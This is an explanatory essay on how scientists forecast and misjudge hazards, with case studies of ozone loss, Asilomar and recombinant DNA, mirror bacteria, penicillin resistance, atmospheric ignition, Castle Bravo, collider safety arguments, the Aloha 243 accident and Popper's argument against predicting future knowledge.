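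The models left out the chemical reactions that take place on clouds. Most chlorine in the stratosphere is normally in compounds that don't attack ozone, such as hydrogen chloride. During the Antarctic winter, the stratosphere becomes cold enough for thin clouds to form, and these compounds react with each other on the surfaces of the cloud particles and release chlorine gas. When the sun returns, sunlight splits the gas into chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone.

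Molina and Rowland warned in 1974 that they had included only reactions between gases, and that scientists knew almost nothing about what chlorine did on solid or liquid particles. The surprise later came from this gap, but they could not tell in advance whether filling it would make the predicted loss larger or smaller. They were right about the hazard, but the forecasts built on their work were wrong about its size, place and speed. In 1984, a year before the Antarctic measurements appeared, someone who trusted the latest forecast of a 2 to 4 per cent loss could have made a reasonable case for relaxing the controls.

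Governments adopted a convention on the ozone layer in 1985 and agreed in Montreal in September 1987 to control CFC emissions, as Rowland (1987) recounts in *This Week's Citation Classic*. The Montreal Protocol was only partly a reaction to the Antarctic hole. Negotiators signed it before scientists had announced the results of the aircraft flights that tied the loss firmly to chlorine. Stricter controls followed in the 1990s. In *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion by Chlorofluorocarbons (Nobel Lecture)*, Rowland (1996) reported that some CFCs had stopped accumulating, but he still expected large Antarctic losses until the middle of the twenty-first century, in line with the long delay that he and Molina had calculated in 1974.

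In 2009, Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues simulated the "world avoided", in which nobody controls CFCs and production grows by 3 per cent a year. By 2065, two-thirds of the world's ozone is gone. The simulation overstates the value of foresight, because it assumes that nobody reacts as the ozone disappears. Real governments would presumably have acted at some point after 1985, but the theory helped them act sooner. When the hole appeared, scientists already suspected chlorine and had spent a decade measuring its reactions, so they needed only about two years to explain the hole. Without the theory, they would have started with an unexplained drop in the readings from one remote station.

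### Recombinant DNA

The ozone chemists could measure the speed of each reaction in a laboratory, but molecular biologists of the same period faced a possible hazard that nobody knew how to quantify. It came from recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, traces the worry to an experiment that the biochemist Paul Berg was preparing at Stanford. Berg planned to join bacterial genes to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Janet Mertz, a student in his laboratory, wanted to know whether the gut bacterium *E. coli* could then copy the virus's DNA.

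The microbiologist Robert Pollack heard about the plan and telephoned Berg on 28 June 1971 to object. His concern rested on facts that biologists already accepted. SV40 can make human cells in a dish look like tumour cells, and *E. coli* lives in human intestines. According to Fredrickson, scientists handled viruses on open benches and sucked cultures into glass tubes by mouth, with only a cotton plug to stop the liquid. So a laboratory worker might swallow bacteria that carried the virus's genes.

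For the experiment to cause harm, the laboratory bacteria would also have to survive in the gut, and the viral genes would have to get out of them and into human cells. Nobody had tested either step. There was some evidence about the virus itself, because SV40 had contaminated batches of polio vaccine, and a survey in 1961 and 1962 found antibodies to it in many of the people vaccinated. This showed that people had been exposed to the virus, but not what its genes would do if bacteria multiplied them in the gut. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Berg put off the experiment because he could not be certain that he and his staff were safe.

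By the summer of 1973, scientists at other laboratories had given *E. coli* a working gene for antibiotic resistance. In July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues) asked scientists everywhere to defer experiments that gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, or that joined DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. The paper acknowledged that its concern was about "potential rather than demonstrated risk", since there were few experimental data. The National Library of Medicine describes the pause as the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science and says that everyone observed it.

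About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide whether to end the pause. The conference's summary statement recommended that most of the work go ahead, with precautions matched to the estimated risk of each experiment.

| Level of risk | Experiments it covered | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards that scientists could assess accurately and expected to be very small | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
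| Low | New kinds of organism that seemed no more harmful than the originals | No sucking up liquids by mouth, restricted entry, safety cabinets for work that makes fine droplets |
| Moderate | A significant chance of causing disease or upsetting an ecosystem | Gloves, air pressure kept below that outside, bacteria poorly able to multiply outside the laboratory |
| High | Possibly severe disease or ecological damage | Air locks, showers on leaving, treated exhaust air and waste, rigorously tested bacteria |

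The participants thought some experiments too dangerous even for the highest level of containment, including work with the DNA of highly pathogenic organisms. They had most confidence in using bacteria that could not live outside a laboratory. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the recommendations into guidelines in 1976. These required the middle grade of weakened *E. coli* to be so feeble that only one cell in 100 million would be expected to survive outside. A litre of dense culture can contain around a trillion cells, so about 10,000 might survive a spill, and the air locks and cabinets were still needed.

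The Asilomar statement also acknowledged that many of the hazards might prove smaller or less likely than people feared, and called for regular reassessment. In the best-known test that followed, NIH scientists put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into *E. coli* and exposed mice to the bacteria. The viral DNA was far less infectious in that form than the virus itself. After a slow and bitter revision, NIH greatly eased the rules for the standard laboratory strain in January 1979. A note to *Excerpt from Donald S. Fredrickson's diary* attributes the change to a growing realisation that foreign DNA in this strain did not pose the environmental hazards that scientists had feared.

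The pause was probably both a false alarm and a sensible way to gain information. The hazard turned out not to be serious, at least for the experiments that most laboratories wanted to do. The evidence for this is much better than it was for Y2K, because laboratories and drug companies have since grown engineered bacteria for decades under light precautions. Whether the pause was sensible depends, as with any precaution, on whether the chance of an accident was above the break-even probability. Suppose the pause and the rules sacrificed three years of the research's benefits and would have removed the danger completely. If an accident would have done harm equal to 300 years of those benefits, the delay was worth it as long as the chance of an accident was above 1 per cent, but nobody in 1975 could say whether it was.

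The ethicist LeRoy Walters reaches a similar verdict in a foreword to Fredrickson's memoir. He thinks that the research turned out to pose no unique dangers, that the rules delayed it by two or three years at most, and that caution was still prudent given what people knew then. Walters served three terms on the committee that oversaw the rules, so he is partly judging his own work. Fredrickson, who directed NIH at the time, is harsher. He writes that the Asilomar restrictions "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks", because scientists had to do experiments to find out how dangerous the research was.

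The problem he complained about was avoidable. It made sense to restrict experiments done for other purposes, but experiments designed to measure the hazard were the quickest way to end the restrictions and deserved priority in the most secure laboratories. Walters sees a related fault in the 1976 guidelines, which lacked a clear procedure for revision, so some proposals to relax a rule looked like attempts to break it.

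More reassessments appeared around Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary in 2025, and they focused more on who had made the decisions and what they had left out than on whether the biologists had been right about *E. coli*. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that Asilomar's legacy is its model of scientists regulating themselves rather than its specific rules. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, points out that the participants discussed accidents but not weapons. Members of the Soviet delegation were involved in a secret biological weapons programme that their country had recently begun. The participants also barely mentioned commerce, although two Californian universities had quietly applied for a patent on a key technique. Cobb adds that many participants accepted rules partly because they feared the government would impose stricter ones.

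The 1975 agreement also depended on conditions that no longer exist. NIH paid for the great majority of the work and could withdraw its money from anyone who broke the rules. The virologist Michael Imperiale told Michigan Public (2025) that very few people were then doing this kind of research, so they could keep it more or less under control. The tools have since become cheap and widespread, and he finds it hard to imagine such a meeting happening again.

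### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues gave a warning even further ahead of any accident. *Confronting risks of mirror life* is about organisms that do not exist. Many of the molecules of life come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of hands. Every known organism builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed. Evolution can't produce one from existing life, because it works in small steps and would have to reverse everything at once, but Adamala and colleagues think scientists might eventually be able to make one.

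The paper had 38 authors working in nine countries, according to JCVI, the research institute founded by one of them, Craig Venter. They also published a technical report of about 300 pages. They estimated that the ability to make mirror bacteria was at least a decade away, and two of them later wrote in Think Global Health that it might take 10 to 30 years.

Katarzyna Adamala and her colleagues start from the well-tested principle that biological molecules recognise each other by shape. Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* quotes Adamala comparing this to a left glove, which won't fit a right hand. An immune system detects invaders partly by cutting up their proteins and displaying the pieces, and the molecules that do this evolved to bind proteins of the normal handedness. If they could not bind mirror proteins, the body might respond weakly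 or late to an infection. Outside the body, for the same reason, the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror ones, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them. A mirror bacterium might therefore infect an unusually wide range of species and persist in the environment between hosts. Adamala and her colleagues say they can't rule out lethal infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

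The support for the different parts of this argument is uneven.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Immune systems would have trouble with mirror molecules | Experiments in which mirror proteins resisted cutting and did not reliably trigger antibodies |
| Mirror bacteria would get into the body | Ordinary bacteria regularly pass through small injuries and leaks in the skin, gut and lungs |
| They could feed themselves there | Some ordinary bacteria grow well on nutrients that have no handedness, but nobody has observed a mirror one |
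| Viruses and predators would not control them | Inference from chemistry, which is strongest for the viruses |
| They would kill many kinds of host and spread around the world | Inference from the other claims |

Findings about a mirror protein may not hold for a living mirror bacterium. A growing colony damages tissue and releases waste, and a body might respond to that even if it didn't recognise the bacteria. Some of its defences, such as acids and oxidising chemicals, don't depend on handedness. A mirror bacterium would also be unable to use many of the nutrients that its competitors live on, and freedom from predators would help it little if it were starving. Adamala and colleagues accept this disadvantage, but they think that nutrients without handedness are plentiful enough in many environments and inside hosts. As with ozone, the disagreement is about quantities, and nobody has measured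 the most important ones for mirror bacteria. Michael Kay, one of the authors, says in IFLScience's *What are mirror bacteria and are they a threat to humanity* that there isn't enough information for a definitive estimate of the risk.

Kay and his colleagues report that most of them were sceptical at first, and that some had hoped for years to create mirror bacteria. People who argue against their own research plans are less likely to be exaggerating for personal advantage, but this is only evidence about their sincerity and does not test any of the claims in the table.

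Scientists can test parts of the warning about mirror bacteria without making one. They can expose immune cells to isolated mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce, and Adamala and colleagues recommend this research. If immune systems responded strongly to a wide range of these molecules, the warning would be much weaker. A complete test would require the bacterium itself, and Adamala and colleagues don't think anyone could contain it reliably. Participants at Asilomar relied on bacteria too weak to live outside the laboratory, but Adamala and colleagues argue that a weakened mirror bacterium might recover through evolution or human error, and that once it existed, somebody else could remove the safeguards. They also doubt that antibiotics or other countermeasures could work across whole ecosystems.

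Adamala and colleagues therefore recommend that nobody make mirror bacteria, that funders refuse to support attempts, and that governments consider controls on some of the materials an attempt would need. McCarty and Moorhouse, in *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, conclude that it is best not to find out whether the danger is real. That conclusion depends on how much people would give up by forgoing the technology. The same decision about recombinant DNA in 1975 would have prevented the development of the engineered microbes that now make insulin. For mirror bacteria the sacrifice looks small, because chemists can make useful mirror molecules, including possible drugs, without a living organism. Adamala and colleagues want that chemistry to continue without new restrictions. When people would give up little, even a fairly low probability of harm justifies acting. Controls on research that merely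 brings mirror life closer would require giving up more, so they would need better evidence.

Supporters of the warning planned discussions in Paris, Manchester and Singapore during 2025. Participants at the Asilomar anniversary meeting that February also debated mirror life, and it was among the subjects of the meeting's 27 "entreaties". According to Cobb, the reforms they proposed included rejecting the idea that mirror life is inevitable. The entreaties were not binding, and each needed support from only a tenth of the attendees, or about 30 people.

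### Fleming's warning about penicillin

Alexander Fleming had much firmer grounds for his warning about penicillin resistance in his Nobel lecture in December 1945. Fleming (1945) explained in *Penicillin* that scientists could easily make microbes resistant in the laboratory by exposing them to doses too small to kill them, and that the same thing had occasionally happened in patients. He needed to add only the prediction that anyone might one day be able to buy the drug in a shop.

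Fleming illustrated the danger with an imaginary Mr X, who treats his sore throat with too little penicillin. The streptococci in his throat survive and become resistant. He infects his wife, who develops pneumonia and dies because penicillin no longer works. Fleming's moral was "If you use penicillin, use enough."

Resistance appeared within a few years, as ReAct's *The discovery of antibiotics* notes. At one London hospital, the share of staphylococcus infections that were resistant rose from about 14 per cent in 1946 to 59 per cent in 1948. But Fleming's account of how resistance would arise was wrong in important ways. Penicillin still works against the streptococci that cause sore throats. In the hospital, resistance spread mainly because some staphylococci could already destroy the drug, and heavy use killed their competitors. Telling people to take enough penicillin would not have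 prevented that.

Fleming may have given a different warning much earlier. Bill Frankland, a doctor who had worked with him, told Imperial College London in an interview at age 106 that he remembered a 1936 lecture in which Fleming said doctors would overuse penicillin and bacteria would become resistant. If he remembered correctly, Fleming made this forecast before penicillin was in general medical use, and it was closer to what happened than the story of Mr X. But the account rests on one man's memory of a lecture more than eighty years earlier, and the 1945 text warns about doses that are too small, not about overuse.

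Britain acted on part of the 1945 warning. The Penicillin Act of 1947 made the drug available only on prescription, so Mr X could no longer buy it himself. But he could still ask his doctor for it, and doctors kept prescribing it freely.

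## When the safety calculation may itself be wrong

Scientists also use theory to declare that an activity is safe. The ozone chemists identified a real hazard even though the models built on their work got its size wrong. A similar mistake in a declaration of safety can do more damage, because people who believe the declaration stop taking precautions. The mistake matters most when the possible disaster would leave no survivors to learn from it.

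### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In July 1942 a small group of physicists met at Berkeley, California, to discuss nuclear weapons. According to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023), Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski were among them. In a 1991 interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled Teller pointing out that air is mostly nitrogen, and that two nitrogen nuclei can react and release a great deal of energy. If a bomb made the air hot enough, the reaction might heat the air next to it until that reacted too, and so on around the world.

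Robert Oppenheimer, who soon became head of the Los Alamos laboratory, took the idea seriously enough to travel to see his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile, Bethe calculated whether two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react and found it "incredibly unlikely". He said his calculation quickly convinced Teller and Oppenheimer. Konopinski later did the calculation more thoroughly.

The best-known version of the argument is Los Alamos report LA-602, which Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote in August 1946, 13 months after Trinity, the first atomic bomb test. Konopinski and Teller had apparently written an earlier report in 1943, so the physicists may not have relied on exactly the same argument before the test.

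The 1946 argument compares the rate at which hot air gains energy from nuclear reactions with the rate at which it loses energy as radiation. Electrons in the hot air give off this radiation as they swerve past nuclei, and it escapes because the surrounding air is transparent to it. A reaction can spread only if the gain exceeds the loss.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so Konopinski, Marvin and Teller deliberately exaggerated the danger. They assumed that two nuclei would react whenever they touched, which gave each nucleus a target area of 2 barns (a barn is the unit physicists use for such areas). In experiments that fired neutrons at nitrogen, the target area had peaked at about an eighth of a barn, or about 16 times smaller.

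Even on these assumptions, the loss exceeded the gain at every temperature. But the margin shrank as the air got hotter, and at roughly 100 billion degrees the loss was only about 1.6 times the gain, which the three physicists called disquieting. They added, in a summary quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, that reaching such temperatures would take a bomb larger than 1,000 cubic metres. In a fireball that large, the radiation would carry off even more energy by colliding with electrons, an effect Compton had discovered in the 1920s.

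In "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs", Konopinski, Marvin and Teller concluded that it was "unreasonable to expect" the reaction to spread, which is weaker than calling it impossible. They left open a distant chance that the air might burn in some less simple way, and warned that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might contaminate the atmosphere worldwide. They thought further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and lacked satisfactory experimental support. Teller had admitted in a letter of October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test, when the physicists were extrapolating further from known facts.

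Later work closed most of these gaps. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Livermore weapons laboratory calculated what a self-sustaining explosion would require. They found that the oceans would need about 20 times their actual amount of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and that igniting them would still take a 20-million-megaton bomb.

Popular accounts of the episode often give the risk as three in a million, a figure from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. Inside Science quotes her as saying that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. In 1975 the radiation physicist Horace Dudley repeated the number as the calculated risk, and Horgan's article changes it to one in three million. Bethe replied to Dudley that Buck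 had misunderstood Compton and that ignition was impossible.

Kent (2004), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, finds it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a figure. He notes that LA-602 contains no estimate of the probability and nothing from which to derive one. HotAir's *The fear that a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere* (2019) makes a different mistake by dating the report to six months before Trinity. Writers also often mention that Enrico Fermi took bets at the test on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. Bethe said Fermi never believed it would and was trying to relieve the tension.

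The risk was that the physicists had made a mistake, since the atmosphere could not ignite if their calculation was right. The ratio of losses to gains was not a probability, and it gave little guidance if the calculation was wrong.

### Castle Bravo

Bethe and his colleagues had been wrong about a closely related question. He recalled that in 1942 they thought an atomic bomb might easily ignite liquid deuterium, but they later found this very difficult. They had overestimated the danger of fusion. Twelve years later, American weapon designers underestimated it.

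On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its fuel was a compound of lithium and deuterium. Lithium comes in two forms, and according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, 40 per cent of the lithium in the fuel was lithium-6. The rest was lithium-7. When a neutron hits lithium-6, it produces tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen that fuses readily with deuterium. The designers assumed that lithium-7 would contribute almost nothing, but a fast enough neutron splits it as well:

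⁷Li + n → ⁴He + ³H + n

The reaction makes tritium (³H), which adds to the fuel, and it releases another neutron that can cause further reactions.

The bomb exploded with the force of about 15 million tons (15 megatons) of TNT, two to three times what was expected, depending on the source. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* puts the forecast at 6 to 7 megatons, Brookings puts it at 5 to 6, and Atomic Archive's *The BRAVO Test* puts it at 5 and the actual yield at 14.8.

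Radioactive fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and reached inhabited islands within hours. The authorities evacuated three atolls, and about 665 islanders received excessive doses of radiation. The fallout also hit a Japanese fishing boat, and one of its crew died. The public outcry contributed to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space.

The designers knew that the fuel contained lithium-7, so they could have calculated a worst case by assuming that all the lithium would react. If 40 per cent of the lithium gives 6 megatons, simple proportion gives 15 for all of it. The exact match with the actual yield is luck, since a bomb's yield doesn't scale so neatly with its fuel, but the designers would have known from even this crude estimate to clear a much larger area. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had taken that kind of precaution when they assumed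 that nitrogen nuclei would always react, but a worst case covers only the reactions that somebody has thought to include.

### A formula for flawed arguments

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, work out how much the possibility of such mistakes should affect trust in a very low estimate of risk. When a scientist calculates that a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening, she is assuming that her argument is sound. Let *X* be the disaster and *A* the soundness of the argument. The probability of disaster is then

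P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

The vertical bar means "if". The first half of the sum is the probability of disaster if the argument is sound, multiplied by the chance that it is sound. The second half does the same for an unsound argument.

Suppose a safety calculation puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, the chance that the calculation is seriously flawed is one in a thousand, and the chance of disaster if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. The case where the calculation is sound contributes just under one in a billion to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed contributes one in a million. The total is therefore about one in a million, roughly a thousand times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

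However, the two added inputs are close to guesses, and the total depends heavily on them. The calculated risk is one in a billion in every row of this table.

| Chance of a flaw | Chance of disaster if there is a flaw | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | about 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion | about 1 in a billion |

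Ord and colleagues offer some evidence of how likely a safety calculation is to be flawed. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 medical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff give the wrong dose 1 to 2 per cent of the time when they administer drugs, and about 11 per cent of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors. But many such errors are rounding or copying mistakes that don't change the conclusion, and nobody knows how well these rates apply to physicists' calculations of the risk of a global catastrophe.

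The other input has even less support. Ord and colleagues admit, when they discuss colliders, that people have very little idea what value to give it. It is roughly the probability that someone would assign to the disaster without having seen the argument, so it has to come from other evidence. There was some evidence of this kind for the ignition of the atmosphere. Weapon designers found it hard to start fusion deliberately even in deuterium, which reacts far more easily than nitrogen, so a flaw in LA-602 would not have made the disaster likely.

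One objection to the formula is that it would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do this, so not dropping it seems just as likely to cause the disaster, and the two risks cancel. Another objection is that their own argument may be flawed. They accept this and apply the formula to that argument too. If there is only a 10 per cent chance that they are right to raise a risk estimate from one in a billion to one in a million, the estimate should still rise to about one in ten million.

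*Probing the Improbable* therefore shows that a calculated risk of one in a billion isn't enough to justify believing that the real risk is that low. But the formula can't supply the real figure either. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends using rough and contested expert probabilities because people can't avoid them when doing nothing is one of the options. That is true, and someone forced to choose can at least check whether her decision would change from one row of the table to another. If it would, she needs new evidence more than a better guess.

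The formula becomes more useful when she asks where a flaw might be. Ord and colleagues distinguish the underlying theory, the model that applies it to a particular case, and the calculation. Lord Kelvin's theory was flawed when he estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years, because nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which supplies heat inside the planet. The designers of Castle Bravo had an adequate theory but left a reaction out of their model. NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars in 1999 through a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another was written for metric ones. A second team repeating the sums would probably have caught the unit error, but no amount of checking would have shown Kelvin that he was missing radioactivity.

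### Particle colliders

Particle colliders accelerate particles to nearly the speed of light and smash them together. Critics have feared that a collision could destroy the Earth in one of three ways. It might shift empty space into a state of lower energy, which would spread outwards at the speed of light. It might make a strangelet, a clump of hypothetical "strange matter" that could turn ordinary nuclei into more of itself. Or it might make a black hole that swallowed the planet.

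Physicists' main reply is that similar collisions already happen in nature. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been hitting the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years, many with much more energy than a collider can produce. Suppose the Moon had undergone as many violent collisions as a collider would produce in 100,000 years. If each year's worth had a one-in-10,000 chance of destroying the Moon, its chance of surviving them all would be only about one in 22,000.

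This evidence is stronger than a calculation alone because what happens to the Moon depends on the real laws of physics, including any that physicists have wrong or haven't discovered. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had to list the reactions that might occur in air, whereas cosmic rays have created the conditions for reactions that nobody has listed. In the formula, such evidence lowers the chance of disaster even if the theory of strangelets or black holes is mistaken.

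Cosmic-ray collisions are good evidence that a collider is safe only if they resemble the collisions inside it. A cosmic ray that hits the Moon strikes a stationary target, so anything dangerous it makes keeps moving fast and may pass through the Moon without reacting. A collider's beams meet head-on and can leave a product moving slowly enough to do damage. In 1999, Arnon Dar and colleagues addressed this problem for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven in New York by considering cosmic rays that hit each other in open space. Magnetic fields would slow any strangelets from these collisions, and newly forming stars would absorb them. If strangelets destroyed stars, astronomers would see more stellar explosions than they do. Dar and colleagues concluded that the risk was below two in a billion for each year of operation.

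Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in this argument. If each had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3 per cent chance of a flaw, which they say would easily overshadow the calculated risk of two in a billion. But if the chance of disaster given a flaw were below about one in 1.5 million (two in a billion divided by 0.3 per cent), the calculated risk would still be the larger part of the total.

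In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a subtler gap in the argument from the Earth's survival. Nobody can observe the destruction of their own planet, so even if collisions had destroyed nearly all planets, everyone alive would be on a survivor and would see a reassuring record. To avoid this bias, Tegmark and Bostrom considered when the Earth formed. If such disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a disaster had reached them, but the Earth formed fairly late. They put the risk at less than one in a trillion a year.

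RHIC had been running for five years before anyone noticed this gap. As Ord and colleagues argue, the episode proves that experts can miss an important flaw in a safety argument. It also shows that a flawed argument can reach a true conclusion, because the corrected bound was lower than the original. The correction also relies on assumptions, including a model of when planets formed. Kent adds that the Brookhaven review panel accepted in a revised report that its bounds could fail if certain further pessimistic hypotheses were true.

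The larger collider at CERN, near Geneva, raised concerns about black holes. In 2008, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano responded with several arguments, each meant to hold if the one before it failed. First, several different theories predict that tiny black holes would evaporate at once. If they didn't, the ones that cosmic rays make should carry an electric charge, which would stop them inside the Earth, yet the Earth has survived. If they lost their charge, they could pass through the Earth, but white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop them. Any black hole that could consume the Earth quickly would have consumed those stars too, and astronomers can still see them.

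Backup arguments reduce the chance of complete failure only to the extent that they are independent. If each of three arguments has a one-in-100 chance of a flaw, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that all three fail is one in a million. If the three also share an assumption with a one-in-1,000 chance of being false, the chance that all three fail rises to about one in 1,000. So a fourth argument based on the same physics adds much less than evidence of a different kind.

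*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano, speaking at Oxford, put the probability of a black-hole disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to support a number that small. Ord and colleagues ask how reliable the argument would need to be. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, and a disaster would kill 6.5 billion people, the total risk must stay below about one in 6.5 million. If the safety argument has a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be under 0.15 per cent. They thought nobody had justified so low a figure and wanted further analysis before the collider started.

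Their demand for an explicit estimate was reasonable, but 0.15 per cent is not obviously too low. For the risk to be higher, the collisions would have to be dangerous through some process that several theories exclude and that has not shown up in billions of years of cosmic-ray collisions. CERN's collider began high-energy collisions in 2010 and has done no such harm. But a few years without disaster are weak evidence about the size of the risk, because we would expect them whether it was one in a million or one in a billion.

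### Epistemic accidents

The sociologist John Downer thinks that some engineering mistakes are nobody's fault. In *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010), he defines an epistemic accident as one that happens because a technical assumption proves false, even though people had good reasons to believe it. He argues that careful testing can't eliminate such accidents, because every test simplifies the world, and engineers decide what to leave out by relying on the theories they are trying to check.

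His example is Aloha Airlines flight 243. On 28 April 1988 the plane, a Boeing 737, was flying between two Hawaiian islands at 24,000 feet when an 18-foot section of the cabin roof and walls tore away. The pilots landed safely, but a flight attendant, Clarabelle Lansing, was swept out and died.

The designers had planned for a torn fuselage. Strips of metal called tear straps divided the skin into panels ten inches square. A crack was supposed to turn when it reached a strap, so that a small flap of skin would open and let the air out gently. Boeing tested this by driving blades through a pressurised section. It also pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the number of flights it was designed for. That test produced no major crack, but the Aloha aircraft failed after 89,680 flights.

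As in the Brockton boiler, the weakness was in a lap joint. On early 737s, glue was meant to carry the load between the overlapping sheets. The test fuselage had been new, dry and properly glued, but on this aircraft the glue had failed in places, salt water had got in, and the rivets were carrying the load instead. Tiny cracks grew from many neighbouring rivet holes, then suddenly joined into one crack too long for the straps to stop.

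Downer's claim that the warning signs were visible only in hindsight is hard to accept given *Boeing 737-200*, a history published by the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). According to the FAA, airlines first reported corrosion in these joints in 1970, and Boeing abandoned the design in 1972. By 1987 inspectors had found fatigue cracks in several joints on other aircraft, and Boeing had issued an alert that covered the joint that later failed. The FAA made inspection compulsory for only two of the joints, and the one that failed wasn't among them. Aloha's short flights also wore out its aircraft about twice as fast as Boeing had assumed in its maintenance schedule. A passenger noticed a crack as she boarded but didn't mention it to the crew.

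The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, blamed the airline's maintenance programme for failing to detect the damage. Its report, *Aloha Airlines, Flight 243, Boeing 737-200, N73711*, also lists failures by the FAA and the lack of a permanent repair among the contributing causes.

Downer is right that engineers had sound reasons for one important belief, that the tear straps would work. The FAA says that several tests and the fleet's record had seemed to confirm it. Because everyone expected a tear in the skin to become obvious without causing harm, a special inspection programme for older aircraft left out the thin fuselage skin. Downer also says that his thesis doesn't depend on this accident, and that many accidents, perhaps most, are avoidable. For example, he described the loss of a door plug from a Boeing 737 MAX in January 2024 as a simple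 and preventable error.

He argues more generally that engineers will always hold some false beliefs for good reasons, and that some of these beliefs will cause accidents. This is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show how often such accidents will happen or that any particular one was unavoidable. He expects them to be more common in new designs and to recur until somebody finds the cause, as happened with the de Havilland Comet, an early jet airliner that broke up in flight twice within four months in 1954. Aircraft makers therefore prefer familiar materials, whose failures they have already studied.

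The Aloha accident required both a false belief that the straps would hold and neglect of a joint that people already knew could crack. Finding the cracks and repairing the joint would have prevented the accident, even if nobody had corrected the belief about the straps.

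## Popper's argument that future knowledge cannot be predicted

Karl Popper (1902–1994) argued that people can't predict what they will discover, so they can't predict the parts of history that depend on discoveries. His argument is related to Downer's, but it concerns knowledge that nobody has yet rather than false beliefs that engineers have good reason to hold. David Deutsch later built on it. If Popper is right, his argument also limits forecasts of danger, because new knowledge creates some hazards and removes others.

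### The five steps

Popper was arguing against historicism, his name for the view that social scientists should aim chiefly to predict history and can do so by finding the laws or patterns behind it. His main example was Karl Marx's forecast that capitalism would give way to socialism. Popper grew up in Vienna and was briefly a Marxist in his teens. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he was appalled that Austrian Marxists effectively welcomed fascism in the 1920s and 1930s because they thought it a necessary step towards the collapse of capitalism they had forecast.

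Popper later thought that his book *The Poverty of Historicism* had shown only that historicism was an unfruitful method. In July 1957 he wrote a preface claiming to refute it by logic. The preface, which also opens the Spanish edition, Popper's *La miseria del historicismo* (1972), has five steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
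3. Therefore, nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. There can therefore be no scientific theory of historical development that would support predictions as theoretical physics does.
5. The main aim of historicism is therefore mistaken, and historicism collapses.

Step 3 claims too much. If discoveries influence only part of history, the premises show only that this part cannot be predicted. Popper corrects this himself a few lines later, saying that he has refuted the prediction of historical events only so far as the growth of knowledge may influence them.

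In *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, McDonough (2021) illustrates the argument with Thomas Malthus, the English economist who predicted that a growing population would run out of food. Malthus could not have known what people would later learn about farming and birth control. Part of his reasoning is still correct as a conditional prediction that people will eventually starve if a population keeps growing and its food supply does not. His mistake was to assume that these conditions would hold.

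A forecast can also change what people know. McDonough points out that capitalists could read Marx's account of the flaws in capitalism and use it to prevent the revolution he predicted. People who issue safety warnings also hope to prevent what they predict, and Molina and Rowland got this kind of result when governments cut CFC releases.

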